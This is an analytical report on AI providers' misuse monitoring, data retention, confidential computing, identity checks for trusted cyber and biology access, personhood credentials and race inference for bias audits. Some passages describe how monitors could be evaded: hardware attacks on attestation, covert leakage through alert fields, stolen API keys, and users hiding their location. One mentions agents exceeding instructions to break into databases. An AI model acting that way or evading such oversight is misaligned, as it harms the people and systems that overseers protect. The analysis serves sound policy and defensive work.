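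The example assumes that requests are independent, which makes the method look better than it is. A professional security tester sends suspicious requests every working day and would soon reach eight. Somebody then has to find out whether the account belongs to a tester or an attacker.

In the example, the service would need to keep only a running count for each account, which is much less data than 30 days of text. But reviewers can't tell from a count what the user was doing, and if analysts learn of a new kind of attack, they can't search last week's counts for it. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who sees the real disagreement between the two companies as how much of the original text they need in addition to the derived signals they both use.

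Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as campaigns that become visible only across many requests. It doesn't give a figure for how many attacks the stored conversations have revealed, which makes the benefit of the rule hard to weigh against the surveillance it involves.

### The terms of the rule

The rule covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* also lists their 5.1 and 5.2 successors. Fable is generally available, while Mythos is open only to approved partners. A business with a zero data retention contract could keep those terms for older models but had to turn retention on, usually in a separate workspace, to use the new ones. Customers without such a contract noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

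By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. If automated systems flag something as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. *Extended AI Features* (2026), a notice from Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, adds that the reviewers' software prevents them from copying or exporting what they see. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive audit logs, while other customers presumably have to trust Anthropic to examine its own log.

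Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed its criteria for calling something unsafe. If a confidential document is flagged by mistake, a stranger could therefore read it, and Anthropic could keep it for up to two years instead of 30 days.

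Anthropic does not train Claude on the retained data. According to Harvey, Anthropic may use the reviewers' verdicts ("true positive" or "false positive") to improve its safety systems.

### Objections from banks, hospitals and law firms

In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero data retention would dislike the rule and that the company could lose business, especially if competitors did not adopt the same policy. But it called retention essential for catching sophisticated attacks.

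Much of the difficulty for banks was contractual. A bank that lets a new company hold its data has to tell its customers, amend its contracts and follow its internal rules on storage and audits. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says these concerns came up in talks with more than 100 customers. One group Anthropic worked with represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks, including Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo.

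Human review was a separate problem. Strict rules often govern who may see inside information about a company, reports on drug safety or a client's privileged communications with a lawyer. Even a trustworthy Anthropic reviewer may not be legally allowed to see them. Lawyers also worry that a court might stop treating a document as confidential once an outside company has access to it. Anthropic advises them to consider separately what it can see and which legal protections survive if it does see something.

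Harvey made Fable 5 an optional extra that a law firm's administrator has to manage. Harvey says in its notice that the model does not come with zero data retention, that human review is possible, and that the model does not meet the requirements of HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* lists several set-ups in which a hospital can still send patient data to the new models under the contract that HIPAA requires, all with standard retention. A hospital that relied on zero data retention gets an error message when it tries to use the models. Storing patient data for 30 days is therefore compatible with HIPAA, but some hospitals would have to change their systems, and perhaps their promises to patients.

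The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets a contractor store personal data if there is a legal basis and a suitable contract, though a company has to justify the storage. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the problem when it reports that financial, healthcare and legal firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* is more accurate in calling such retention "awkward to sign off".

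Organizations outside regulated industries also objected. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model while it reviewed the policy, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s 30-Day Data Policy Exposes Enterprise AI Governance Gaps*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the questions.

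In August, Anthropic called retention essential. From September, it let eligible customers, including some of its largest, use Fable with zero data retention until its new system was ready. The concession covered only customers' own internal applications, and Anthropic could withdraw it. The filters on individual requests stayed on. Anthropic evidently thought that a large bank's staff posed less risk than the public. That is reasonable, but it means the blanket rule in June was broader than it needed to be.

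### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the following flow of data:

1. The customer sends a request, and OpenAI's existing software checks it on its own.
2. The prompt and response go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that its staff do not have.
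3. OpenAI's automated systems examine related conversations together and look for patterns of misuse.
4. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI's staff receive only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and may show OpenAI the conversations if it wants to appeal.

OpenAI can therefore penalise a customer without having read the evidence. This protects confidentiality until the customer has to defend itself. For example, a law firm representing an accused hacker might set off an alert by asking the model to explain the client's code. To defend itself, the firm might have to show OpenAI privileged documents.

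The promise that staff never see content has one exception. If OpenAI's software flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, the company keeps it for manual review and legally required reports, even for customers with zero data retention. Few people would want to drop this exception, but it could lead staff to view a clinical photograph that a children's hospital uploaded and the software flagged by mistake.

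OpenAI tested the system with early customers, including Microsoft and Databricks, and planned to begin a wider rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. It does not seem to have published the paper by early December. Without it, outsiders must rely on OpenAI's claim that the software can trace patterns across conversations while nobody at the company can read them.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

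Anthropic's system reached public beta in November. Bonifacic (2026) reported on the 23rd, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. These are usually servers the customer rents from Amazon or Google, and Microsoft's cloud is to follow.

The provider transfers each conversation to the customer's storage and then keeps no copy. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for stolen credentials and for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They can also detect an agent that exceeds its instructions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database.

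When the systems find something, they create a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can retrieve from its storage or feed into its other alarm systems. The case contains no prompts or responses, so an investigator has to look up the conversations in the customer's own logs. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays for the storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer also has to staff the alert queue.

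On Amazon Bedrock and on Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the monitoring, and the data never leaves the provider's environment. Wells Fargo described the arrangement in Anthropic's announcement: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

| | Anthropic's June rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic or a cloud provider | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account |
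| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud provider, unless the customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| Who runs the search for misuse | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on their platforms |
| Who receives alerts | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer |
| Who can read flagged conversations | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
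| Who acts on an alert | Anthropic | OpenAI, and the customer | The customer |

The last column describes a customer that has chosen every protection. Its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review are separate options.

Anthropic said the system "gives customers complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)", according to CX Today. This is true of privacy from Anthropic's staff but not of privacy in general, because a record of each conversation must now exist for a time. Under the old contracts, the provider deleted each conversation at once, so no record existed unless the customer logged it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* cites a Bloomberg report that the 30-day requirement would stay, with the data held elsewhere.

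An intruder can steal such a record, and a court can demand it. In the New York Times' copyright suit, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never had their data. DeepLearning.AI observes that neither company has said whether someone suing the AI provider could obtain logs on a customer's servers. Someone suing the customer could very likely obtain them. Many banks already log their employees' activity, so the additional exposure may be small for them.

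### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Encryption protects stored text, but software has to decrypt the text to search it. As DeepLearning.AI puts it, "our employees can't see it" is a different promise from "our systems can't see it". Both companies make only the first promise. A customer might reasonably ask how to verify that the software does nothing else with the text.

Confidential computing is one possible answer. The software runs in a sealed part of a processor, which encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner and administrators cannot read it. Remote attestation then lets somebody elsewhere check which software is running there:

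1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each processor.
2. When the software starts, the processor calculates a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single line.
3. The customer's computer sends a random number. The processor signs the number and the fingerprint together, which proves that the answer is fresh and comes from a genuine chip.
4. The customer's computer compares the fingerprint with that of a version that experts have examined. Only if the two match does it release the key that decrypts the conversations.

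If a provider secretly added a line of code to copy the text elsewhere, the fingerprint would change and the customer's computer would withhold the key. Apple has used a version of this check since 2024 for the servers that handle AI requests from iPhones. It publishes the approved software in a public log, and the phone won't send data to a server running anything else.

OpenAI appears to be working along these lines. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in the conference talk abstract *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing and attestation can give stronger guarantees than policy alone. The abstract does not name Private Safety Processing. It lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

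Attestation certifies only which program is running. jdblecher's *Privileged by Design* overstates this when it tells law firms that attestation can certify that "no data was retained". Somebody still has to read the program to establish that it retains nothing, and read it again after every update. AI companies are unlikely to publish their misuse detectors, because attackers could practise against them. They could instead let independent auditors inspect the code in confidence and publish the fingerprint of the version they approved. As of September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

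An auditor would look especially closely at what the program is allowed to send out. If each alert names one of 16 categories and one of four severity levels, there are 64 possible alerts, so each carries at most six bits. A thousand alerts carry at most 750 bytes, about a paragraph of text, so a dishonest program could hardly use them to smuggle out a company's documents. A free-text field would remove this protection, and so would a badly limited version of the exception for child abuse images. The alerts themselves can still reveal something useful to a rival, such as that a drug company's account keeps triggering warnings about biology.

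The hardware can also be compromised. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 placed between a server's processor and its memory. The device could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD chips and forge attestations. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so this is a much greater worry for a customer that distrusts the data centre's owner than for one that distrusts only the AI company.

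A customer can avoid part of the problem by hosting the machines itself. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2 December 2026) says regulated businesses can now run Claude inside their own data centres. That changes who owns the hardware, but a customer that runs a provider's monitoring software on it still needs to know what the software does.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

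A corporate customer wants to know if a thief is using its stolen login, one employee is misusing the model, or an agent has gone beyond its instructions, so in these cases its security team is the right recipient for an alert. This may even improve the response because, unlike Anthropic's reviewers, the customer's staff know whether that employee is a security tester.

Alerting the customer fails if the customer is the attacker. A front company would learn that it had been flagged. An honest company may also be tempted to keep quiet if it finds that its own agent has broken into someone else's computers. Anthropic's announcement says that flags "go directly to the customer" and does not mention a copy for Anthropic. Anthropic can presumably still suspend a customer for breaking its usage policy, but it would have to learn of the violation some other way, such as from a victim or from the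 filters on single requests.

OpenAI's design handles this better, because OpenAI would see a run of severe alerts from one account even if the customer ignored them. However, OpenAI also learns a little about every flagged customer. Anthropic's version seems sufficient for a bank with regulators and a large security department, but offering it to a small company that nobody has vetted would be reckless. Its safety therefore depends heavily on which customers Anthropic accepts and how carefully it checks their identity.

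Neither company has explained how it would detect an attack that runs through several customers' accounts. If each customer's logs are stored separately, each set holds only part of the evidence. OpenAI could see that a dozen customers had received the same category of alert on the same day, but it could not read the conversations to check whether they were connected. Anthropic argued in June for comparing data across accounts, and moving the data to the customers may have reduced its ability to do so.

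Detection may also improve more slowly under the new arrangement. Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers learned which alerts were false and could use their verdicts to correct the software. Pogorelec reports that in the new system Anthropic does not train its models or classifiers on customers' conversations. Unless customers volunteer their verdicts, Anthropic may not find out how often its alerts are wrong.

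Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's staff had to judge whether to refer a user to the police. Reviewers cannot make that judgment if they cannot read the user's conversations.

### Consumer accounts and Clio

People with personal ChatGPT or Claude accounts get neither system. Axios reports that Private Safety Processing excludes OpenAI's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which never had zero data retention. Anthropic's June rule did not affect its consumer plans, because the company already stored those conversations. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) extended storage to five years for users who let the company train on their chats.

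There are practical reasons for the difference. An individual has no security team to investigate an alert and usually no cloud storage account. Anyone can also open a personal account, so the customer is more likely to be the wrongdoer. But someone who asks a chatbot about a cancer diagnosis has as strong a claim to confidentiality as a bank does, and less power to negotiate for it. OpenAI's option of storing encrypted text on its own systems could in principle suit consumers if the key were kept on the user's phone, but the company could then no longer read the conversations of users it suspected of planning violence.

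In December 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, another system that limits what its staff see of consumers' conversations. Clio uses Claude to summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries and writes a general description of each group, such as "help with job applications". It leaves out private details and discards groups that contain too few people. Analysts see the descriptions instead of the conversations. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

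Clio also helped with enforcement. It revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search engine spam, though no prompt looked like a clear violation on its own. But to remove the accounts, Anthropic had to trace the group back to individual users.

Later methods developed both the monitoring and the privacy sides of this idea. In February 2025 Anthropic described a way of monitoring AI agents that operate computers, in which software summarises each session and then summarises the summaries, so that reviewers can spot a scheme such as a click farm without reading every session. The same year, Google researchers strengthened the privacy side with Urania, which uses differential privacy. This technique adds random noise so that the published results would be almost the same if any one person's conversations were missing, but the noise also removes some detail.

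Aggregate methods like this work well for learning how people use a chatbot or whether a type of abuse is growing. They are of little use against a lone attacker, because the minimum group size that protects ordinary users' privacy also hides the attacker. Clio also needs conversations to be stored where its software can process them, so a customer whose provider deletes everything immediately would not appear in its results.

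## Identity checks for access to cybersecurity and biology capabilities

A security engineer and a criminal can both ask a chatbot to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. The engineer would use the code to confirm that the flaw is real before fixing it. If the AI company can't tell the two apart, it must either refuse the engineer or help the criminal. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore restrict many such requests by default and relax the limits for people and organisations they have vetted. They do the same for parts of biology, where work on a virus may lead to a vaccine or a weapon.

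To enforce a rule that depends on who is asking, the companies collect passports, business records and evidence of professional standing. None of this shows what someone will do with an answer, so the companies also monitor the people they approve.

### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI introduced identity checks in April 2025 for developers who want to use some advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* currently requires a physical government ID showing the person's full name, date of birth and photo, and sometimes a selfie. A business may also have to give its legal name, address and registration or tax number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

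OpenAI does not accept mobile driving licences or other digital IDs, some of which let the holder withhold details such as their address. Applicants have to photograph the whole physical card instead.

Access to hacking capabilities requires further approval. OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports. Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware, while Red, which is open only to organisations, covers authorised attacks on their own systems.

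Individual applicants for Blue must be adults with a paid plan. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* says they go through a government ID check and "know your customer" screening, a term from banking. They must also log in with a physical security key, so a thief who steals only their password can't get in. OpenAI may ask organisations about their security expertise and the defensive work they plan to do.

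For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts applications only from organisations. The applicant must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and describe research that fits the institution's mission. The institution must name someone to watch for insider threats and must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI therefore relies on the university or drug company, which already knows its scientists, to supervise them.

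### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. The US government helps review every application for the highest tier. If a European grid operator applied for that tier, a foreign government would help decide whether the operator could use the model to test its own network.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | ID and a security key for individuals; details of the organisation and its work | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on the newest |
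| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Further review of the organisation and its work | Fewer refusals on the newest models; access to a specialised cyber model |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | ID, business registration for organisations, and a description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Accreditation, test reports or similar proof; background checks on staff | Penetration testing and writing exploits |
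| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, and a reason the lower tier is not enough | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids |

Anthropic aims to decide Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though Red Team decisions are taking longer. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it is at least a year old, has two certified testers and can show recent work, for example in a redacted report.

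The equivalent for biology is less developed. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported in August 2026 that Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, which made Fable 5 unsuitable for professional drug development. Anthropic planned to fix this through trusted access for vetted researchers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model is highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it through its verification programmes. Individuals can get it through Defense Access, but approval for cybersecurity does not relax the biology safeguards.

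### Who holds the documents

Persona handles identity checks for Anthropic and age checks for ChatGPT, and developers say it also handles OpenAI's organisation checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that Persona stores the ID and selfie, and that Anthropic's staff can view them there when needed, such as during an appeal. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, but the page doesn't give a period, and neither does OpenAI's verification page. For ChatGPT age checks, OpenAI says Persona deletes documents within seven days.

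The supporting evidence in an application may be more sensitive than the applicant's passport. A red team's application can name its leader and include a report on how the team broke into a system. Even if parts of the reports were blacked out, a collection of such applications would help an intruder choose targets.

Anthropic also requires members of its cyber programme to let it store their conversations, unless their organisation has an exemption. A vetted researcher therefore gives up more privacy than an ordinary user, because Anthropic can connect a verified name to a record of attempts to break into computers. This loss of privacy is hard to avoid while the company is giving people access to its most dangerous capabilities, but it makes it harder to justify leaving the ID's retention period unspecified.

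### Who gets refused

Independent researchers can join only the lowest tier at either company, apart from a few exceptions at OpenAI. Such researchers find many security flaws, and a lone expert may be more skilled than a certified employee of a testing firm. But the companies have a reason to treat organisations differently, because an organisation has more to lose from a violation and can supervise its staff.

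Access can also depend on nationality and location. Anthropic's terms exclude a few regions, including China, Iran and Russia, according to an NBC News report that Common Dreams quotes. OpenAI says Daybreak is not available everywhere. In the OpenAI forum thread *Organization Verification Policy*, a user asked whether holders of Russian passports were ineligible even if they lived outside Russia. Another user replied that Persona publishes very little about which countries it supports.

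The US government has also decided who gets access. In June 2026 it blocked Mythos 5 over national security concerns and then allowed limited use, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). DIGIT reports that a group of American organisations regained access first, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for others, including foreign partners.

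Some people fail identity checks for reasons unrelated to risk. A developer writes in *Requesting Staff Assistance* that a Taiwanese ID in Chinese did not match an account in English, and the system then locked and would not accept a passport. OpenAI has admitted that it removed some approved Blue users because of a fault in its verification process, and that they then had to reapply. One of these users reports in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* being found ineligible at the second check, after more than a month of approved use.

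OpenAI's support staff can't override a rejection or explain the checks behind it. Forum complaints don't show how common mistaken rejections are. OpenAI could publish the share of applicants it rejects, and the share of those who later succeed, without revealing anything about an individual.

As with age checks, most of the people refused may be legitimate users if attackers are rare. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them attackers, and the vetting stops 95% of the attackers but rejects 20% of the legitimate applicants. It would admit five attackers and turn away 1,980 legitimate applicants, about 21 for each attacker it stopped.

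*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, recommends matching controls to each tool's risk and preserving fair access. The strictest checks would then apply only to the few tools that could do the most harm, so fewer scientists would face them.

### Do the checks stop misuse?

There is little public evidence on whether vetting prevents misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved Fable or Mythos, and in that case someone illicitly used a model's outputs to train another model. Vetting may have kept attackers away from Mythos, but the report shows about as little misuse of Fable, which anyone could use for part of that period, so the models' filters may have prevented more of the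 misuse. The report also omits any misuse that Anthropic didn't notice.

Stolen accounts are a proven way around identity checks in general. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's API key, a code that lets software use Claude, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Anthropic does not say that the key came with trusted access. Its cyber programme requires members to replace their keys at least every seven days, which would have limited the attacks to a week unless the thieves could steal the new key too. From 15 December 2026, even the programme's lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived keys.

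A genuine professional record does not prove good intent either. The same report describes an attacker who broke into and extorted two companies, and who claimed to have also earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from them for reporting security flaws. Anthropic invites people who hunt for such rewards to apply for Defense Access.

Identity checks are even harder to apply in biology. Anthropic cut off several groups of researchers in 2026 after they hid where they were or what they were working on. One group wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic could not determine whether the researchers meant any harm. They may have been legitimate scientists in a banned country who hid their location only to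 use Claude.

Some of these researchers reached Claude through another company's platform. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the platform automatically sent rejected prompts to a different AI model. An identity check on the platform's owner would not have identified the scientists using it, and Anthropic's refusal may only have sent their prompts to a competitor.

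### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

Someone who wants to avoid an AI company's checks can rent computers and run a different model on them. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the US Commerce Department to draft rules that would make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The department proposed them three years later, under President Biden. Providers would have to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and keep them for two years after the account was closed or last used. They would also have to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

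Although the proposal is aimed at foreigners, a provider would have to collect enough information from everyone to find out who is foreign, just as an age check has to assess adults. The department had not finalized the rules by the end of 2025. Trump revoked the Biden order behind the AI reporting duty in January 2025, but the 2021 order remained in force. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government apply export controls to foreigners who use advanced chips over the internet.

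Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a narrower scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Cloud companies would check only customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models. This would spare nearly everyone else, but it would miss an attacker who runs a finished model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

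### What banks have learned

Banks have verified their customers' identities for decades to make money laundering harder. A US bank must keep a customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes and must report suspicious transactions to the government. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools and so benefits from high estimates, estimated in 2023 that fighting financial crime costs $206 billion a year worldwide. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized about 0.2% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) concludes that anti-money-laundering rules affect criminal finances by less than 0.1% and cost over a hundred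 times what they recover.

These figures probably understate the benefit, because they count money seized but not crimes deterred. But criminals can easily avoid the checks by using shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman had people pose as customers and email over 3,700 firms that set up companies. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for none. An attacker could apply for trusted access through a shell company, though Anthropic's demand for a year of business history and certified testers would slow this down.

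Identity rules also exclude honest people. In the World Bank's 2017 Global Findex survey, about a fifth of adults without a bank account gave a lack of documents as one reason. About 1.7 billion adults had no account, so a fifth is roughly 340 million people.

Trusted access to AI should shut out far fewer people than that, because most people never need to write an exploit. But in other ways AI companies have the harder task. A bank can see the amount, sender and recipient of a payment, and a court can sometimes freeze the money afterwards. An AI company sees only a conversation, and it can't take back an explanation once someone has read it. Launderers also need to keep using banks, and almost all banks have to check their customers. An attacker may need only one answer, and can try several models to get it.

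### Personhood credentials

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The number of people behind them is unknown, since one person can open many accounts. A company can prevent duplicate accounts by recording every user's passport, but it could also do so without learning anyone's name.

*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, describes a credential that lets people prove to a website that they are human and not an AI program, without revealing anything else about themselves. An issuer, such as a government, gives someone the credential after confirming that they are a real person. Each issuer must give a person only one, and nobody must be able to trace its use, even if the issuer and the websites compare records.

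To limit people to one account each, the phone keeps a long secret number, s. When its owner signs up to a service, the phone calculates

pseudonym = F(s, name of the service),

where F is a function that nobody can run backwards to find s. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof that s belongs to a valid credential and that it calculated the pseudonym correctly.

A person always gets the same pseudonym at a given service, so a chatbot company would recognise someone who tried to open a second account or return after a ban. The person would have a different pseudonym at another service, and the two companies could not match the pseudonyms. If there were five issuers, one person might obtain five credentials and open five accounts, but the number of issuers would still limit the total.

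Such a credential would have made it harder for the Tumbler Ridge attacker to open a second ChatGPT account. It would not have shown that she was dangerous when she opened the first, because it shows only that the holder is a person. It also cannot show that someone works in security or has permission to test a system, so it could replace passports for enforcing account limits but not the vetting for trusted access.

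Checking that each person enrolls only once also requires data, so someone who is anonymous to every website may still have had to give an issuer information about their body. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises and compares a code derived from each scan with the codes of everyone already enrolled. By 2025 it had verified over ten million people. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there in March 2024, and Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data in May 2025.

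People can also sell or rent out their credentials. *Compressed to 0*, by Puja Ohlhaver, Mikhail Nikulin and Paula Berman, examined Idena, an online network that tried to limit each person to one account by having everyone solve puzzles at the same time. Some operators paid other people to solve the puzzles and then controlled their accounts. Ayae Ide and Tanusree Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people in the United States and the EU about personhood credentials, and some suggested regular biometric checks. Such checks would make credentials harder to rent out but would collect more data from everyone.

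### Models that need no account

These checks don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Developers can train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often undo that training, and nobody sees what they ask.

The US government restricted Anthropic's models in June after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. According to DIGIT, Anthropic replied that other models, including Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaw. Kimi's developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, has published the weights of earlier K2 models. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and finding one flaw is much easier than running a whole attack. Still, a passport check on Claude does little to protect against anything a free model can also do.

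The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, tried to limit misuse by excluding the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. In 2025 researchers showed that further training on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans could restore some of the missing ability. A developer that wants to keep such an ability from strangers therefore has to keep the model on its own servers and decide who can use it.

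Identity checks are most useful for capabilities that open models don't yet have. Once an open model has a capability, a company could drop the check for it and delete the passport copies it collected, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to do so on its verification page.

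## Auditing AI for discrimination without knowing people's race

Enforcers of rules about age, identity and purpose use personal data to restrict what people can do, whereas auditors checking for discrimination use it on people's behalf. To find out whether a hiring, lending or advertising system treats Black people worse than white people, an auditor has to compare the results for the two groups, which requires knowing or estimating who belongs to each.

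Companies often do not know people's race. US law requires mortgage lenders to ask applicants their race but generally forbids car lenders to do so. EU law bans processing data on ethnic origin, religion or health unless an exception applies. Leaving race out of a model's data makes discrimination harder to measure but does not prevent it, because the model can pick up much the same information from postcodes, schools and shopping habits.

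### Inferring race from a surname and an address

American auditors often estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Unlike ChatGPT's age prediction, it needs no record of what people write, only a name and an address, which most lenders already hold. It combines them with census tables on surnames and neighbourhoods. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) gives the formula, in which "∝" means "is proportional to":

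P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | area).

An equivalent calculation starts from the surname and adjusts for the area. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B, and a member of B is three times as likely as a member of A to live in a certain neighbourhood. Multiplying each share by its relative likelihood gives weights of 60 × 1 = 60 for A and 40 × 3 = 120 for B. Someone with that surname in that neighbourhood therefore has a 120/180, or two-thirds, chance of belonging to B.

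*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024), which describes a method for LinkedIn, gives the example of a person called Diaz in the ZIP code 90403. BISG estimates an 81% chance that this person is Hispanic and a 13% chance that they are white.

The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where they live. This assumption often fails for broad groups. The census tables put people of Vietnamese and Indian descent in one Asian category, but Nguyens and Patels tend to live in different places. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) reduces the error by using voter files to see which surnames are common in which areas. Census data also undercount minorities and omit many of their rarer surnames. BISG can't help with disability, because surnames and addresses don't reveal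 it.

### How wrong guesses change the measured gap

Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. An auditor infers everyone's group, and 20% of the people in each inferred group belong to the other group. The approval rate is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66% for inferred A and 54% for inferred B, so the auditor measures a gap of only 12 points.

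If p is the share of inferred A who really belong to A, and q is the same share for B, then

measured gap = (p + q − 1) × true gap.

This holds only if the mistakes are unrelated to approval. Otherwise, the method can exaggerate the gap. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants. Half of group B live in segregated neighbourhoods, where the lender approves 40% of them, and half live in mixed neighbourhoods, where it approves 60%. If the auditor recognises only the first half as B and counts everyone else as A, the measured approval rates are 40% for B and 67% for A. The measured gap is 27 points, though the true gap is still 20.

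Standard estimates based on BISG assume that race is unrelated to the outcome once the auditor accounts for surname, address and other recorded facts, which is awkward for a study of discrimination. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proposes a method that instead assumes surnames affect the outcome only through race. This is plausible for a credit model that never receives names, but less so for a recruiter who dislikes foreign-sounding names.

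Errors matter more when an audit leads to payments. In 2013 the lender Ally Financial agreed to pay $80 million to minority borrowers after US agencies said its policies had overcharged them for car loans. Nobody had recorded the borrowers' race, so the agencies used BISG to estimate the overcharge and to help decide who might be owed money. An error could send a cheque to a white borrower or deny one to a Black borrower who was owed money.

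### Meta's housing advertisements

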